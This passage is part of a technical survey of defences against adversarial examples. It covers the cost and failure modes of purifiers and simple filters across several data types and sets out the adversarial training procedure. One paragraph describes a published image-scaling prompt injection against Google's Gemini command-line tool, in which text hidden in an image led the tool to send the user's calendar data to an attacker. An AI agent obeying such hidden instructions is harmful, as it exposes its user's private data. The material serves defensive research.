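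The two TextVQA results differ in the number of cleaned copies as well as in resolution. The 4.0-point loss came from a vote among 20 copies, and the 35.7-point loss from a vote among eight. A single copy at native resolution lowered accuracy by 10.8 points on average. Making 20 copies one after another takes 28 seconds, at 1.41 seconds each, and the agent's model has to answer the question 20 times. Compared with a single copy, the vote therefore recovers about 7 points but adds about 27 seconds of preprocessing.

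On 1,000 further questions, preprocessing still reduced clean accuracy far more with resizing (41.5 points) than without it (5.9 points). But the loss can be large even at native resolution. When Lin and colleagues repeated the test with another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, clean accuracy fell by 58.8 points with resizing and 26.5 points at native resolution.

Attackers alter the important parts of an image, so a defender can't safely leave those parts unprocessed to preserve accuracy on clean images. When Lin and colleagues blanked out the photo of the requested product, the agent's accuracy fell to 21.0%, about what it would get by guessing among five cards. Blanking out another product's photo left it at 93.5%. Cleaning only the product photos lowered accuracy as much as cleaning the whole page, while cleaning everything except the photos lowered it by 0.8 points. Text was also most vulnerable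 where it mattered most. With equal effort, changing only the letters fooled the agent on half the images, while changing an equal area elsewhere fooled it on 5%.

### Waiting for the purifier

A camera recording 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. One draw of the four-step purifier takes 1.05 seconds, or about 32 frames, before any voting. Four draws in a row take 4.2 seconds, or 126 frames. A car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres during a single draw. These times are for an H100, a data-centre GPU far more powerful than the computers in most cars and cameras.

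With 32 GPUs in rotation, the system could clean every frame, but each answer would still arrive more than a second late. A shopping agent can probably tolerate that delay, so the main concern there is the cost of the GPUs. Cleaning a million pages a day with four draws per page would occupy about 49 H100s with the four-step purifier and about 2,100 with the 200-step one. Batching draws might reduce both numbers.

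Purifiers have become much faster. Nguyen and colleagues timed several on ImageNet images with one H100. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds per image, Lee and Kim's eight-round version took 46.98, and NADD took 1.08. Purification also takes longer at higher noise levels, because more noise takes more steps to remove. *DRIFT*, a 2025 paper on learned filters (unrelated to the robot attack of the same name), reports 5.52 seconds for DiffPure at a low noise level and 17.07 at three times that level. The paper's own filter took 0.4 milliseconds.

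*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) trained a diffusion model to clean an image in a single step. This took about 0.1 seconds per ImageNet image, or three camera frames, compared with about 11 seconds for DiffPure on the same GPU. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 points. Robust accuracy was 74.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255, but this figure needs caution because DiffPure scored 73.0% in the same comparison, while the DiffPure paper had reported only 40.9%. The attack probably didn't take the purifier into account.

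Lei and colleagues also ran an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Their method kept 59.0% accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier and 34.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 53.8% and 16.6% for DiffPure. The attack had only ten steps, so a longer one might succeed more often. A one-step purifier also takes less computation to attack, because the attacker computes gradients through only one run of the network.

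Purification is harder to run on small devices. In *LightPure*, Khalili and colleagues (2024) built a one-step purifier for the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. It took about 200 milliseconds, or six video frames, for images of only 32 × 32 pixels. It lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and almost zero on traffic signs, but the defender has to train it separately for each kind of data. The purifiers they compared added from 4 to more than 50 times the time classification takes alone.

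Faster purifiers also exist for video and laser-scanner data. *FMVP* (2026) reports cleaning a video clip in 1.44 seconds, compared with 35.91 for DiffPure. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) describes a small purifier for laser-scanner data that ran on a test car's onboard computer. Some purifiers are therefore now fast enough for real-time use, but it is less clear whether they are robust enough, because most have faced fewer adaptive attacks than DiffPure.

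### How cheap the simple filters are

*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) reports that bit-depth reduction took 0.02 milliseconds per image, Gaussian blur 0.15 and JPEG compression 0.74. The classifiers took 390 to 844 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so even JPEG added less than 0.2% to the classification time.

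When the model is fast, preprocessing can take longer than the model itself. *AdROD* (2026), which tests defences for object detectors in cars, reports that detection with JPEG compression took 6.7 times as long as detection alone, because the compression ran on the main processor. The undefended detector needs about 14 milliseconds per frame on the paper's in-car computer. If the same ratio holds on that computer, JPEG would raise the time to about 95 milliseconds, too slow for a 30-frame-per-second camera. A gradient-smoothing filter took only 1.1 times as long as the detector alone, but it lowered the detector's average precision on clean images from 0.562 to 0.472. JPEG lowered it to 0.537, and adversarial training, which adds no time per image, lowered it to 0.539.

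A filter can also slow down other parts of a system. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a setup in which a small model on the device answers when it is confident and sends other images to a larger model in the cloud. It tested twelve settings of JPEG, bit-depth reduction, noise and other simple filters. The strongest lowered the small model's clean accuracy by up to 6.1 points, and none raised it. Filtering also made the small model less confident, so the share of ordinary requests sent to the cloud rose by up to 7.5 points. Each cloud request takes 27.4 milliseconds, so a 7.5-point rise adds about 2 milliseconds to the average request, more than the 1.3 milliseconds the small model takes in total. The filters gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew about them and wanted to overload the cloud model, since the attacker could still send at least 99.8%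 of requests there.

### When the protection repays its clean cost

Suppose that attackers have altered a share p of all inputs. Preprocessing lowers accuracy on the other inputs by the clean cost c and raises accuracy on the attacked ones by g points. Overall accuracy then changes by

p · g − (1 − p) · c

This is positive only if

p > c / (c + g)

With c = 3 and an illustrative g = 50, the threshold is 3/53, or 5.7%. If a service receives a million inputs a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, the preprocessor would correct 500 answers and spoil almost 30,000.

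This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they often aren't. A face-recognition lock does more harm by admitting a stranger than by asking its owner to try again. If each error on an attacked input does w times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to c / (c + w · g). With w = 100, preprocessing reduces total harm once attackers send more than 0.06% of the inputs, or about one in 1,700. The decision therefore depends less on the filter than on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do, which few papers discuss.

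We can put rough limits on g for Lin and colleagues' shopping agent. The undefended agent was right on at most 17 of the 60 attacked pages (28.3%), so the four-step purifier gained at least 59 points against the unaware attacker, which puts its threshold at 4.8% or lower. Against the informed attacker, the threshold is between 5% and 9%, or higher if the 57.5% accuracy is an overestimate. JPEG compression at quality 60 loses the same accuracy on clean pages, but the agent is then right on only 8.3% of pages altered by an informed attacker. Even if the undefended agent got every attacked page wrong, JPEG would raise overall accuracy only when attackers had altered more than a quarter of all pages.

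These thresholds are sensitive to small errors in c. Lin and colleagues measured the 3.0-point accuracy loss on 200 pages, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 6.5. With g = 50, a true loss of 6.5 points would double the threshold to 11.5%, and a loss of zero would make the purifier worth having however rare attacks are. Most evaluations focus on robust accuracy, but if a system is rarely attacked, its defender would learn more from a large sample of ordinary inputs.

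### Small networks and pretrained encoders

A filter that reduces one network's accuracy on clean images by a given amount may not have the same effect on another network. Most of the early tests of simple filters used large image classifiers, whereas phones and cameras often run networks such as MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which save computation by filtering each channel of the image separately before mixing the channels. Mukta and colleagues compared both with ResNet50, a conventional network, on 500 images that all three classified correctly. They used the fast gradient sign method and assumed an attacker who didn't know about the filters.

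On EfficientNetB0, the 14 filter settings lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 45 points, with an average of 23, and none recovered more than 0.6% of the images that the attack had fooled. One Gaussian blur setting lowered clean accuracy by 26.0 points and recovered 0.6% of the fooled images. By the formula above, it would improve overall accuracy only if attackers had altered at least 98% of all inputs. The best filter recovered 26.0% of the fooled images on MobileNetV2 and 52.2% on ResNet50.

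Mukta and colleagues attribute the difference to how the small networks process channels, but they tested only three networks and one single-step attack, which is not enough to establish that. Oddly, the measured difference between clean and attacked images for EfficientNetB0 was the same at every attack strength. They attribute this to the network's internal rescaling of its inputs, which may also explain the near-zero recovery. MobileNetV2 did not have this problem, but its recovery still fell below 9% when the attack was larger. These results are reason enough to test a filter on the network it will protect before relying on published results for ResNets.

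When a company fine-tunes a public pretrained encoder for its own task, attackers can download the same encoder. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested defences on an ImageNet encoder fine-tuned to recognise traffic signs. The paper used two attacks, AdvEncoder and PAP, which need the public encoder but no knowledge of the final task. As defences, it tried nineteen transformations, including blur, noise, JPEG and simulated weather, at five strengths.

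AdvEncoder succeeded more than 40% of the time against every transformation, even at the transformations' greatest strength. PAP succeeded more than 55% of the time against all of them except Gaussian blur. Fog and snow effects lowered clean accuracy by more than 50 points on average at their weakest setting, but nobody would choose artificial fog as a defence, so this drop is weak evidence about practical filters. The attack results matter more because the attackers had not adapted to any of the transformations.

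Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned briefly on a new kind of image can't lose much detail to a filter before its accuracy drops. This weakens the argument that filters suit shared encoders because such encoders are hard to retrain, although Belousov and colleagues got good results from dithering with a different encoder and attack. Zhou and colleagues did not test diffusion purifiers because they thought training one would take too much computation for a company with limited resources. A company whose images resemble ordinary photographs could download a trained diffusion model instead.

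### Purifying only suspicious inputs

A system can save time by running a quick check on every input and purifying only those it flags. The average time per input is the time for the check plus the flagged share multiplied by the time for purification. The saving depends mostly on how long the check takes and what share of inputs it flags.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses a light round of purification to check which audio clips need full purification. For one of the three detectors tested, the check took 6.05 seconds per clip and full purification took another 42.34. The check flagged 5.1% of ordinary clips and 93.0% of attacked ones, so the average ordinary clip took 8.23 seconds instead of more than 42. With another detector, it flagged 23.9% of ordinary clips. The check took at least six seconds per clip with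 both detectors.

*AdROD* has a trigger that adds much less time. Its on-demand version tracks objects from frame to frame and runs extra detectors only when an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames. In normal driving, this takes 1.03 times as long as the detector alone. Under attack, it takes about five times as long, which still allows 13.9 frames per second on the in-car computer and meets a 100-millisecond deadline for perception. But the trigger needs video and works only if the detector has already found the object at least once.

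A check can also reduce the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs, because most of them reach the model unchanged. If it flagged 5.1% of ordinary inputs and 93.0% of attacked ones, the earlier example with c = 3 and g = 50 would break even at about 0.3% attacked inputs instead of 5.7%. This assumes that the flagged ordinary inputs lose no more accuracy than average when purified, but they may well be the harder ones. It also assumes that attackers don't know about the check, since an attacker who did would try to fool the model and avoid the flag at the same time.

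## Inputs and systems that cannot take a transformation

Some transformations delete information the model needs, and in some systems the defender has no way to insert a transformation. Faster hardware would not solve either problem, though it would shorten most of the delays described in the previous section. Some preprocessing steps also introduce new vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit.

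A preprocessor changes only the model's copy of an input. A program still runs after a malware detector has filtered its copy of the bytes, and a doctor still sees the full scan. But the model has to decide from a copy in which evidence is missing or wrong. This causes fewer problems for photographs than for other types of data, because neighbouring pixels are similar and small changes rarely alter what a picture shows. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) point out in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that defenders have to design a transformation for each type of data.

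### Executable files

The bytes of a program are codes, so two bytes with similar values can have unrelated or opposite meanings. On Intel-type processors, 116 can stand for "jump if equal" and 117 for "jump if not equal". Rounding away the last bit, which nobody would notice in a photograph, turns the second instruction into the first. The detector then examines a program with different logic from the one on the user's computer.

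The evidence that a program is malicious can also take up very few bytes. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial set of detection rules on a sample of programs and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule.

Surprisingly, the RS-Del defence deletes almost the whole file. It removes each byte at random with a fixed probability p, classifies many of the resulting fragments and returns the most common answer. With p = 99.5%, a 250-kilobyte program shrinks to fragments of about 1,250 bytes.

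Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. A fragment is unaffected if all r of them happen to be deleted, which has probability pʳ. If a share μ of the original file's fragments gave the right answer, the share for the altered file is at least

μ − 1 + pʳ

and the majority answer cannot change while this stays above one half. With μ close to 1 and p = 0.995, that allows 137 or 138 changed bytes, since 0.995¹³⁷ is about 0.503. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit covers inserted and deleted bytes.

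On the first dataset, RS-Del with 99.5% deletion gave a median guarantee of 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file, and lowered clean accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. On the second, 99% deletion guaranteed only 68 bytes and lowered clean accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%. RS-Del also reduced the success of four of six published attacks, although most of the six changed far more bytes than the guarantee covers.

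Deletion probably works better than rounding because the surviving bytes keep their true values. A fragment contains on average less than one byte of a 128-byte signature, so the detector must rely on patterns spread across the file, which it has to learn by training on fragments. Huang and colleagues note that conventionally trained classifiers generally do badly under this kind of smoothing. RS-Del therefore does not work as a filter in front of an existing scanner.

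### Financial records and network traffic

The fields of a financial record often depend on one another. A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% interest a month has an instalment of $332. If a filter rounds this to $350, the instalment implies a yearly rate of nearly 16%, while the interest field still gives 12%. Unusual values may also be what a fraud detector looks for.

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested a simple filter that clips any number more than three standard deviations from the average. They measured PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model picks out rare cases. The attacker could change only fields a real attacker might control, and had to keep the record valid.

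| Dataset | No defence | Clipping | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.412 | 0.367 | 0.453 |
| Loans (Lending Club) | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.501 | 0.326 | 0.577 |

Clipping never helped, and was unlikely to, because the attacker could move each number by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which rarely pushes it past the clipping point. Clipping must mostly have altered genuine extreme values instead. On a fourth dataset, of card payments with anonymised fields, neither defence helped, but the scores varied too much between runs to rank the two.

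A bank could instead leave the numbers unchanged and reject impossible records. In an ordinary attack on the loan data, an average of only 3.7 altered records both fooled the model and passed the checks. When Zeng and colleagues made the attack recalculate the instalment after every step and change only the borrower's own fields, the average rose to 2,832.3. On the online payments, however, restricting the attacker to fields they could realistically change cut the successes from 93.7 to 4.3. The payment model relied more on fields that attackers can't change, which protected it better than any filter in the test.

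Rounding port numbers in network traffic records can merge two unrelated services, since port 443 usually carries encrypted web pages and port 445 usually carries Windows file sharing. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied randomised smoothing to traffic records and let the detector abstain when its predictions on the noisy copies had no clear enough majority. One detector abstained on 68% of the samples when noise was added to all 25 fields, and on 8% when noise was added only to the 14 fields that an attacker can set directly.

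The detector had trained with noise on those 14 fields, which explains much of the difference. The advantage in certified accuracy (the share of inputs with a correct and guaranteed answer) shrank from as much as 72 percentage points to between 4 and 19 when the comparison was with detectors trained with noise on every field. As with RS-Del, the transformation depends on retraining. On two datasets, detectors had certified accuracies of 14% to 57% without noise training and 68% to 100% after it. On a third dataset, the usual amount of noise training was not enough.

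*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, by Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024), is a counter-example. They put a diffusion purifier in front of an unchanged detector, and accuracy under attack rose from 2% to 78%, while clean accuracy fell from 86% to 80%. The best setting used 44 of 1,000 noising steps, and after about 600 the flows were too noisy to classify. These results show that traffic records can still be classified after purification, but they are weak evidence about an informed attacker because the single-step attack did not account for the purifier.

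Filters also did poorly in the wider comparison by Chen and colleagues, where neither feature squeezing nor noise added at prediction time was the best single defence on any of the four intrusion datasets. Adversarial training was best on two, and training with added noise was best on the other two.

### Medical images

A medical finding can be smaller than the detail that a filter removes. Microcalcifications, specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer, are typically 0.1 to 0.5 mm across. *MammoDiff*, a system that looks for abnormalities in mammograms, shrinks images from about 2,500–3,300 pixels on the longer side to 256. If that side covers 25 cm, each remaining pixel covers about 1 mm. A 0.5 mm speck fills at most a quarter of a pixel's area, and a 0.1 mm speck about 1%. According to the paper, the low resolution probably contributed to the system's 40% rate of missed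 cases. The purifiers in the previous section use the same 256 × 256 format, although MammoDiff itself is not a defence.

A diffusion purifier might also erase a tumour from a scan. Diffusion-based anomaly detectors often do this on purpose, by redrawing a scan as a healthy one and marking what changed. A purifier trained mostly on healthy scans could do it by accident, and the classifier would receive an image of what looks like healthy tissue. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that DiffPure and two other diffusion purifiers significantly alter image details, and that defenders often overlook this loss because they tune purifiers by accuracy. If only a few scans in a test set contain small tumours, erasing them would barely change overall accuracy.

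Simple filters have done badly on chest images too. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, a 2026 audit of clinical models, tested Gaussian smoothing on a COVID-19 classifier under attack. Smoothing lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 34.7%, which the paper attributes to the loss of fine texture. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), smoothing and JPEG compression helped slightly against the paper's own attack. The study measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks an image with the disease above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.444 without a defence, 0.458 with smoothing, 0.465 with JPEG and 0.536 with the strongest adversarial training, which is still too close to guessing for hospital use.

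Some medical images tolerate more change. *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* tested a model that marked breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes on microscope slides. Compressing the slide images to 4% of their original size lowered the model's score (AUC) from 0.81 to 0.79. Stronger compression lowered it to about 0.4. The slides had been scanned at 40× magnification, but the model worked at 5×, so it probably never used the detail that mild compression removes. The experiment involved no attacks, so it shows only that compression can have little effect on performance on clean images. A hospital considering a filter should check it separately on the smallest findings it needs to detect.

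### Speech

Speech sounds such as "s" and "f" differ mainly in faint high-frequency noise, which heavy compression tends to discard. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) measured how this affects two speech recognisers, using PGD attacks computed without accounting for the compression. The table gives the word error rate, so lower is better.

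| Input | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean speech | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attacked, no defence | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attacked, then MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attacked, then Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attacked, then Mimi (neural codec) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

MP3 and Opus compression halved Whisper's errors under attack, but wav2vec 2.0 made more errors with compression than under the attack alone. The bitrates were extremely low, at 8 kilobits per second for MP3 and 4.5 for Opus, so these results don't show how compression at ordinary MP3 bitrates would perform.

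The neural codec did much better at a similar bitrate because it has learned the patterns of speech. An encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and the codec replaces each list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A second codebook approximates the error left by the first, a third approximates the error that still remains, and so on. A decoder then rebuilds the sound. Using more codebooks preserves the speech better but can also preserve the attack.

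Choosing the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient, so Prescott and colleagues first used BPDA with averaged gradients, which treats the codec as if it returned its input unchanged. Even at five times the budget in the table, Mimi kept Whisper's error rate at 7.0%. They then replaced the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all entries and gradually sharpened the weights during the attack. This attack did far more damage and largely removed the advantage of a medium number of codebooks. Neural codecs are good evidence that speech can survive a transformation, but the case that they protect against an informed attacker is weak.

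### Sealed devices, bought services and approved products

In some systems, the defender cannot filter the input before it reaches the model. Sony's IMX500 image sensor runs a neural network on the sensor chip and can output the results without the image, so the buyer of a finished camera may never have an image to filter. The camera's manufacturer is in a better position because it can choose what runs on the chip.

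A company that buys access to a model through an API can filter images before sending them, but it doesn't control all of the preprocessing, because the supplier usually resizes the images afterwards and may not say how. A company that buys a finished moderation tool can't filter the images first if users upload directly to the tool, because they never pass through the company's own systems.

Approval rules can restrict adding a filter even to a product that could technically run one. In the United States, the maker of a medical device cleared through the common 510(k) route must submit a new notification to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. FDA guidance from 2017 exempts software changes whose only effect is to strengthen cybersecurity. A filter that alters every scan would probably not qualify, because it can change the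 diagnosis of patients whose scans nobody attacked. Makers can get certain planned changes approved in advance.

These rules also apply to retraining, so they do not favour adversarial training over preprocessing. They matter most to a hospital that wants to add its own filter to a supplier's product, because no regulator would have reviewed the combination. It is unclear how often any of this happens. Published cases of a regulator or supplier refusing a defensive filter are hard to find, and the argument rests mainly on the wording of the rules.

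### Attacks on image scaling

Nearly every image system already preprocesses its inputs by resizing them, because models expect images of a certain size. Xiao and colleagues showed in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) that an attacker can exploit resizing to give the model a completely different picture from the one people see.

Suppose a system shrinks an image from 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224 by nearest-neighbour scaling. This method keeps one pixel from each block of 10 × 10 and ignores the other 99. The attacker sets the pixels it keeps to the values of a second, hidden picture. People looking at the full-size image see the original with some faint speckle, while the model receives only the hidden picture. For other scaling methods, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that satisfies

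‖scale(x + δ) − hidden picture‖∞ ≤ ε

where ε is now a small tolerance for errors in the hidden picture. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size, but nothing about the model. Xiao and colleagues also succeeded against commercial image services from Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent that kept these details hidden. Adversarial training can't help here, because the model may be right about the picture it receives.

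In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring and colleagues traced the weakness to scaling methods that read a small, fixed neighbourhood around each sampling point, however much they shrink the image. If the system instead averages all 100 pixels in a block, an attacker who changes one of them can shift the result by at most 2.55 of the 255 brightness levels, so the hidden picture disappears. This is a rare case where preprocessing removes the weakness itself, and it requires little more than choosing a different scaling method.

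Many systems were still vulnerable to image-scaling attacks years later. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which describes successful attacks on several Google products, including the Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on Android. The images hid written instructions that became legible only after scaling. In one demonstration, the command-line tool followed the instructions and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker, because its settings allowed such actions without confirmation. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, failing that, showing users the image the model will receive.

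Ordinary preprocessing can also hinder an attacker. In *Preprocessors Matter!* (2023), Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini studied attackers who see only the model's final answers. A single step such as resizing or cropping made existing query attacks up to seven times less effective, because the attacks wasted queries on changes that the step removed. Sitawarin and colleagues then identified a system's preprocessor with only a few hundred queries and adapted the attack to it, which made the attack as effective as it had been on the model alone. Steps that a system needs anyway therefore give it some protection, but not against an attacker who identifies them and adapts.

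### Stickers and printed patches

An attacker working in the physical world can't set individual pixels, so they print a pattern and put it where a camera will see it. The pattern can cover a small area of the image but change that area completely, and mild filters have little effect on such large changes.

If a patch covers 50 × 50 pixels of the image, the attacker controls the output of a 3 × 3 median filter at 2,496 of those 2,500 pixels. The attacker sets all nine pixels in the filter's window inside the patch and six of nine along its edges, but only four of nine at its four corners. Rounding to 3 bits moves a value by at most 16 levels, but a white sticker on a red sign can change the green and blue channels by 150 or more. JPEG compression mainly removes fine detail, but a patch that has to survive printing and a camera consists largely of coarse shapes.

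Attackers usually design patches to survive much larger disturbances as well, commonly by averaging gradients over random sizes, angles and lighting. This is the same EOT method that defeats random preprocessing. A purifier is also unlikely to remove a patch, because it models ordinary photographs, which contain stickers and posters.

Stronger settings can work, as heavy JPEG compression did in most of the robot tests described earlier. Video offers another defence. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that the effect of physical adversarial objects varied widely from frame to frame. They suggest treating this variation as a possible sign of attack.

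### When nobody can retrain the model

These limits matter less to a defender who has no alternative. Shukla, Turaga and Anand (2020), in *GraCIAS*, argue for preprocessing on the grounds that many defenders lack access to the model, its training data or enough computing power. They cite one robust ImageNet model that took 52 hours to train on 128 GPUs. Their method, which needs only the image itself, makes several randomly blurred copies, finds the main patterns the copies share and rebuilds the image from those patterns.

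Some preprocessing methods don't meet this condition because they require fine-tuning the model. Shukla and colleagues exclude the Barrage of Random Transforms for this reason, and it also rules out RS-Del and Li's smoothing. The methods that remain include simple image filters, diffusion purifiers, neural speech codecs and safer scaling. Of these, only safer scaling removes the weakness it addresses.

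Morimoto and colleagues propose a defence that needs no transformation designed for a particular data type. Many attacks push an input only just past the decision boundary. When a detector flags an input, their method attacks it again to move it away from the model's current answer, and returns the new answer once it changes. They tested this on images and speech. The method needs the model's gradients but no retraining, and it is less reliable when the first attack pushed the input far past the boundary. It also depends heavily on the detector, because a clean input flagged by mistake would go from a right answer to a wrong one.

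Even a company that owns its model may be unable to replace it quickly. Evtimov and colleagues found that other software often expected a model's outputs to follow a particular distribution. Systems that worked with stored outputs had to keep the old model running until the new one had produced enough data, so known weaknesses could persist for a long time. Engineers could respond faster to new attacks by leaving the model unchanged and adding separate defences. Such defences are difficult to design, though, because many applications have no clear definition of a valid input. A filter can also disrupt software that depends on the model's outputs, as in Gu and colleagues' tests with a cloud model, so an operator who adds one quickly still has to check that software.

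## How to carry out adversarial training

A defender who has the model's weights and training data can change the model instead of its inputs. Adversarial training follows the ordinary training procedure but replaces each training image with an attacked version, computed against the current model. All the extra computation happens before deployment, so the finished model runs as fast as an undefended one.

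### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the allowed change δ that most raises the loss on each image x with label y. The outer minimisation trains the model on the changed images. If the loss were small for every allowed change, no attack within the budget could succeed. PGD only approximates the maximum, so adversarial training does not guarantee this in practice.

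In the linear model of the first section, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The attacker shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weight sizes, which came to 0.96, so the model withstands the attack only if its score favours the right answer by more than 0.96. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 1.5. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), its ordinary loss is 0.20. Under attack, the score falls to 0.54 and the loss rises to 0.46. Every weight adds to the attacker's shift, so a weight is worth keeping only if its pixel separates the classes by more than the attacker can undo, which many faint patterns don't do. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived this form of logistic regression and noted that the penalty on the weights can fade once the model is confident enough.

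Adding random noise of the same size as the attack to training images gives little protection, because the noise's effects on the network's output mostly cancel out. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Networks trained on noisy images misclassified 86% to 90%, while a network trained on attacked images misclassified 17.9%. These were single-step attacks, so the 17.9% is weak evidence of how well the network would resist PGD.

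The worst change δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that updating the weights on the current attacked images still lowers the maximum loss if the loss is smooth and δ truly maximises it. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network under PGD, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different changes with very similar losses, which suggests that one run gets close to the highest loss that a gradient attack can reach.

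### One training step and its cost

The usual settings for CIFAR-10 are ε = 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255. One training step on a batch of images then goes as follows:

1. Shift every pixel value by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255.
2. Take ten PGD steps of 2/255 from there, pulling every value back inside the budget after each one.
3. Run the model on the attacked images with their correct labels, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

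Suppose a pixel has the value 130 and the random shift takes it to 125. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel moves to 127, 129 and so on until it reaches the limit of 138. Ten steps of 2 cover 20 levels, which is more than the 16 between the two ends of the budget, so a pixel that starts at one end can still reach the other.

The defender then discards the attacked images. In the next epoch (the next pass through the data), the defender attacks each photograph again, because the weights have changed.

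Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the model, and the weight update needs another pair. With 10 attack steps, that makes 11 pairs where ordinary training needs one. The increase in computation is less than elevenfold, because the attack doesn't need gradients for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts a backward pass as two forward passes if it computes those gradients and as one if it doesn't. By this count, an ordinary training step takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes and the procedure above takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, nearly eight times as much. TRADES, the variant that Bartoldson and colleagues used, takes 27, or nine times as much.

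Measured times can follow the simpler count closely. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed one epoch of CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card. It took 105 seconds with a seven-step attack (eight pairs), 25 seconds with a one-step attack (two pairs), and 13 seconds with a method that uses the same backward pass for the attack and the weight update (one pair). If ordinary training takes a day, the ten-step version should therefore take 8 to 11 days.

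The procedure has changed little since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained for 100 epochs with ten steps of the same size, and they describe their settings as consistent with earlier work.

### The budget and the attack

The threat model is the most important setting, because the network learns to withstand the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier on changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, and its accuracy dropped sharply when changes went slightly beyond that limit. The adversarially trained network in the DiffPure comparison failed almost completely when the attacker bent the image instead. A defender who expects attacks with stickers should therefore include them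 in the training images.

A larger budget can harm training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image. A large budget can also change what a small image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their labels, and their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also produce such images, in which case the model would train on wrong labels.

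Training needs only a few attack steps, because computation grows in proportion to the number of steps and the loss levels off after the first few. Restarting the attack from several random points is also unnecessary in training, because every epoch draws a new starting point. The attack used for testing should be stronger. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training to 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

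### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Goodfellow and colleagues originally generated attacks with the single-step fast gradient sign method and weighted the loss on clean and attacked images equally. This reduced the compute needed for adversarial training to a practical level, but Mądry and colleagues found that with larger perturbations, the networks learned to handle single-step attacks and had no robustness to PGD.

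Wong and colleagues showed that a random starting point largely fixes this. They trained the same small network in several ways on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, and tested each version with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
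| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

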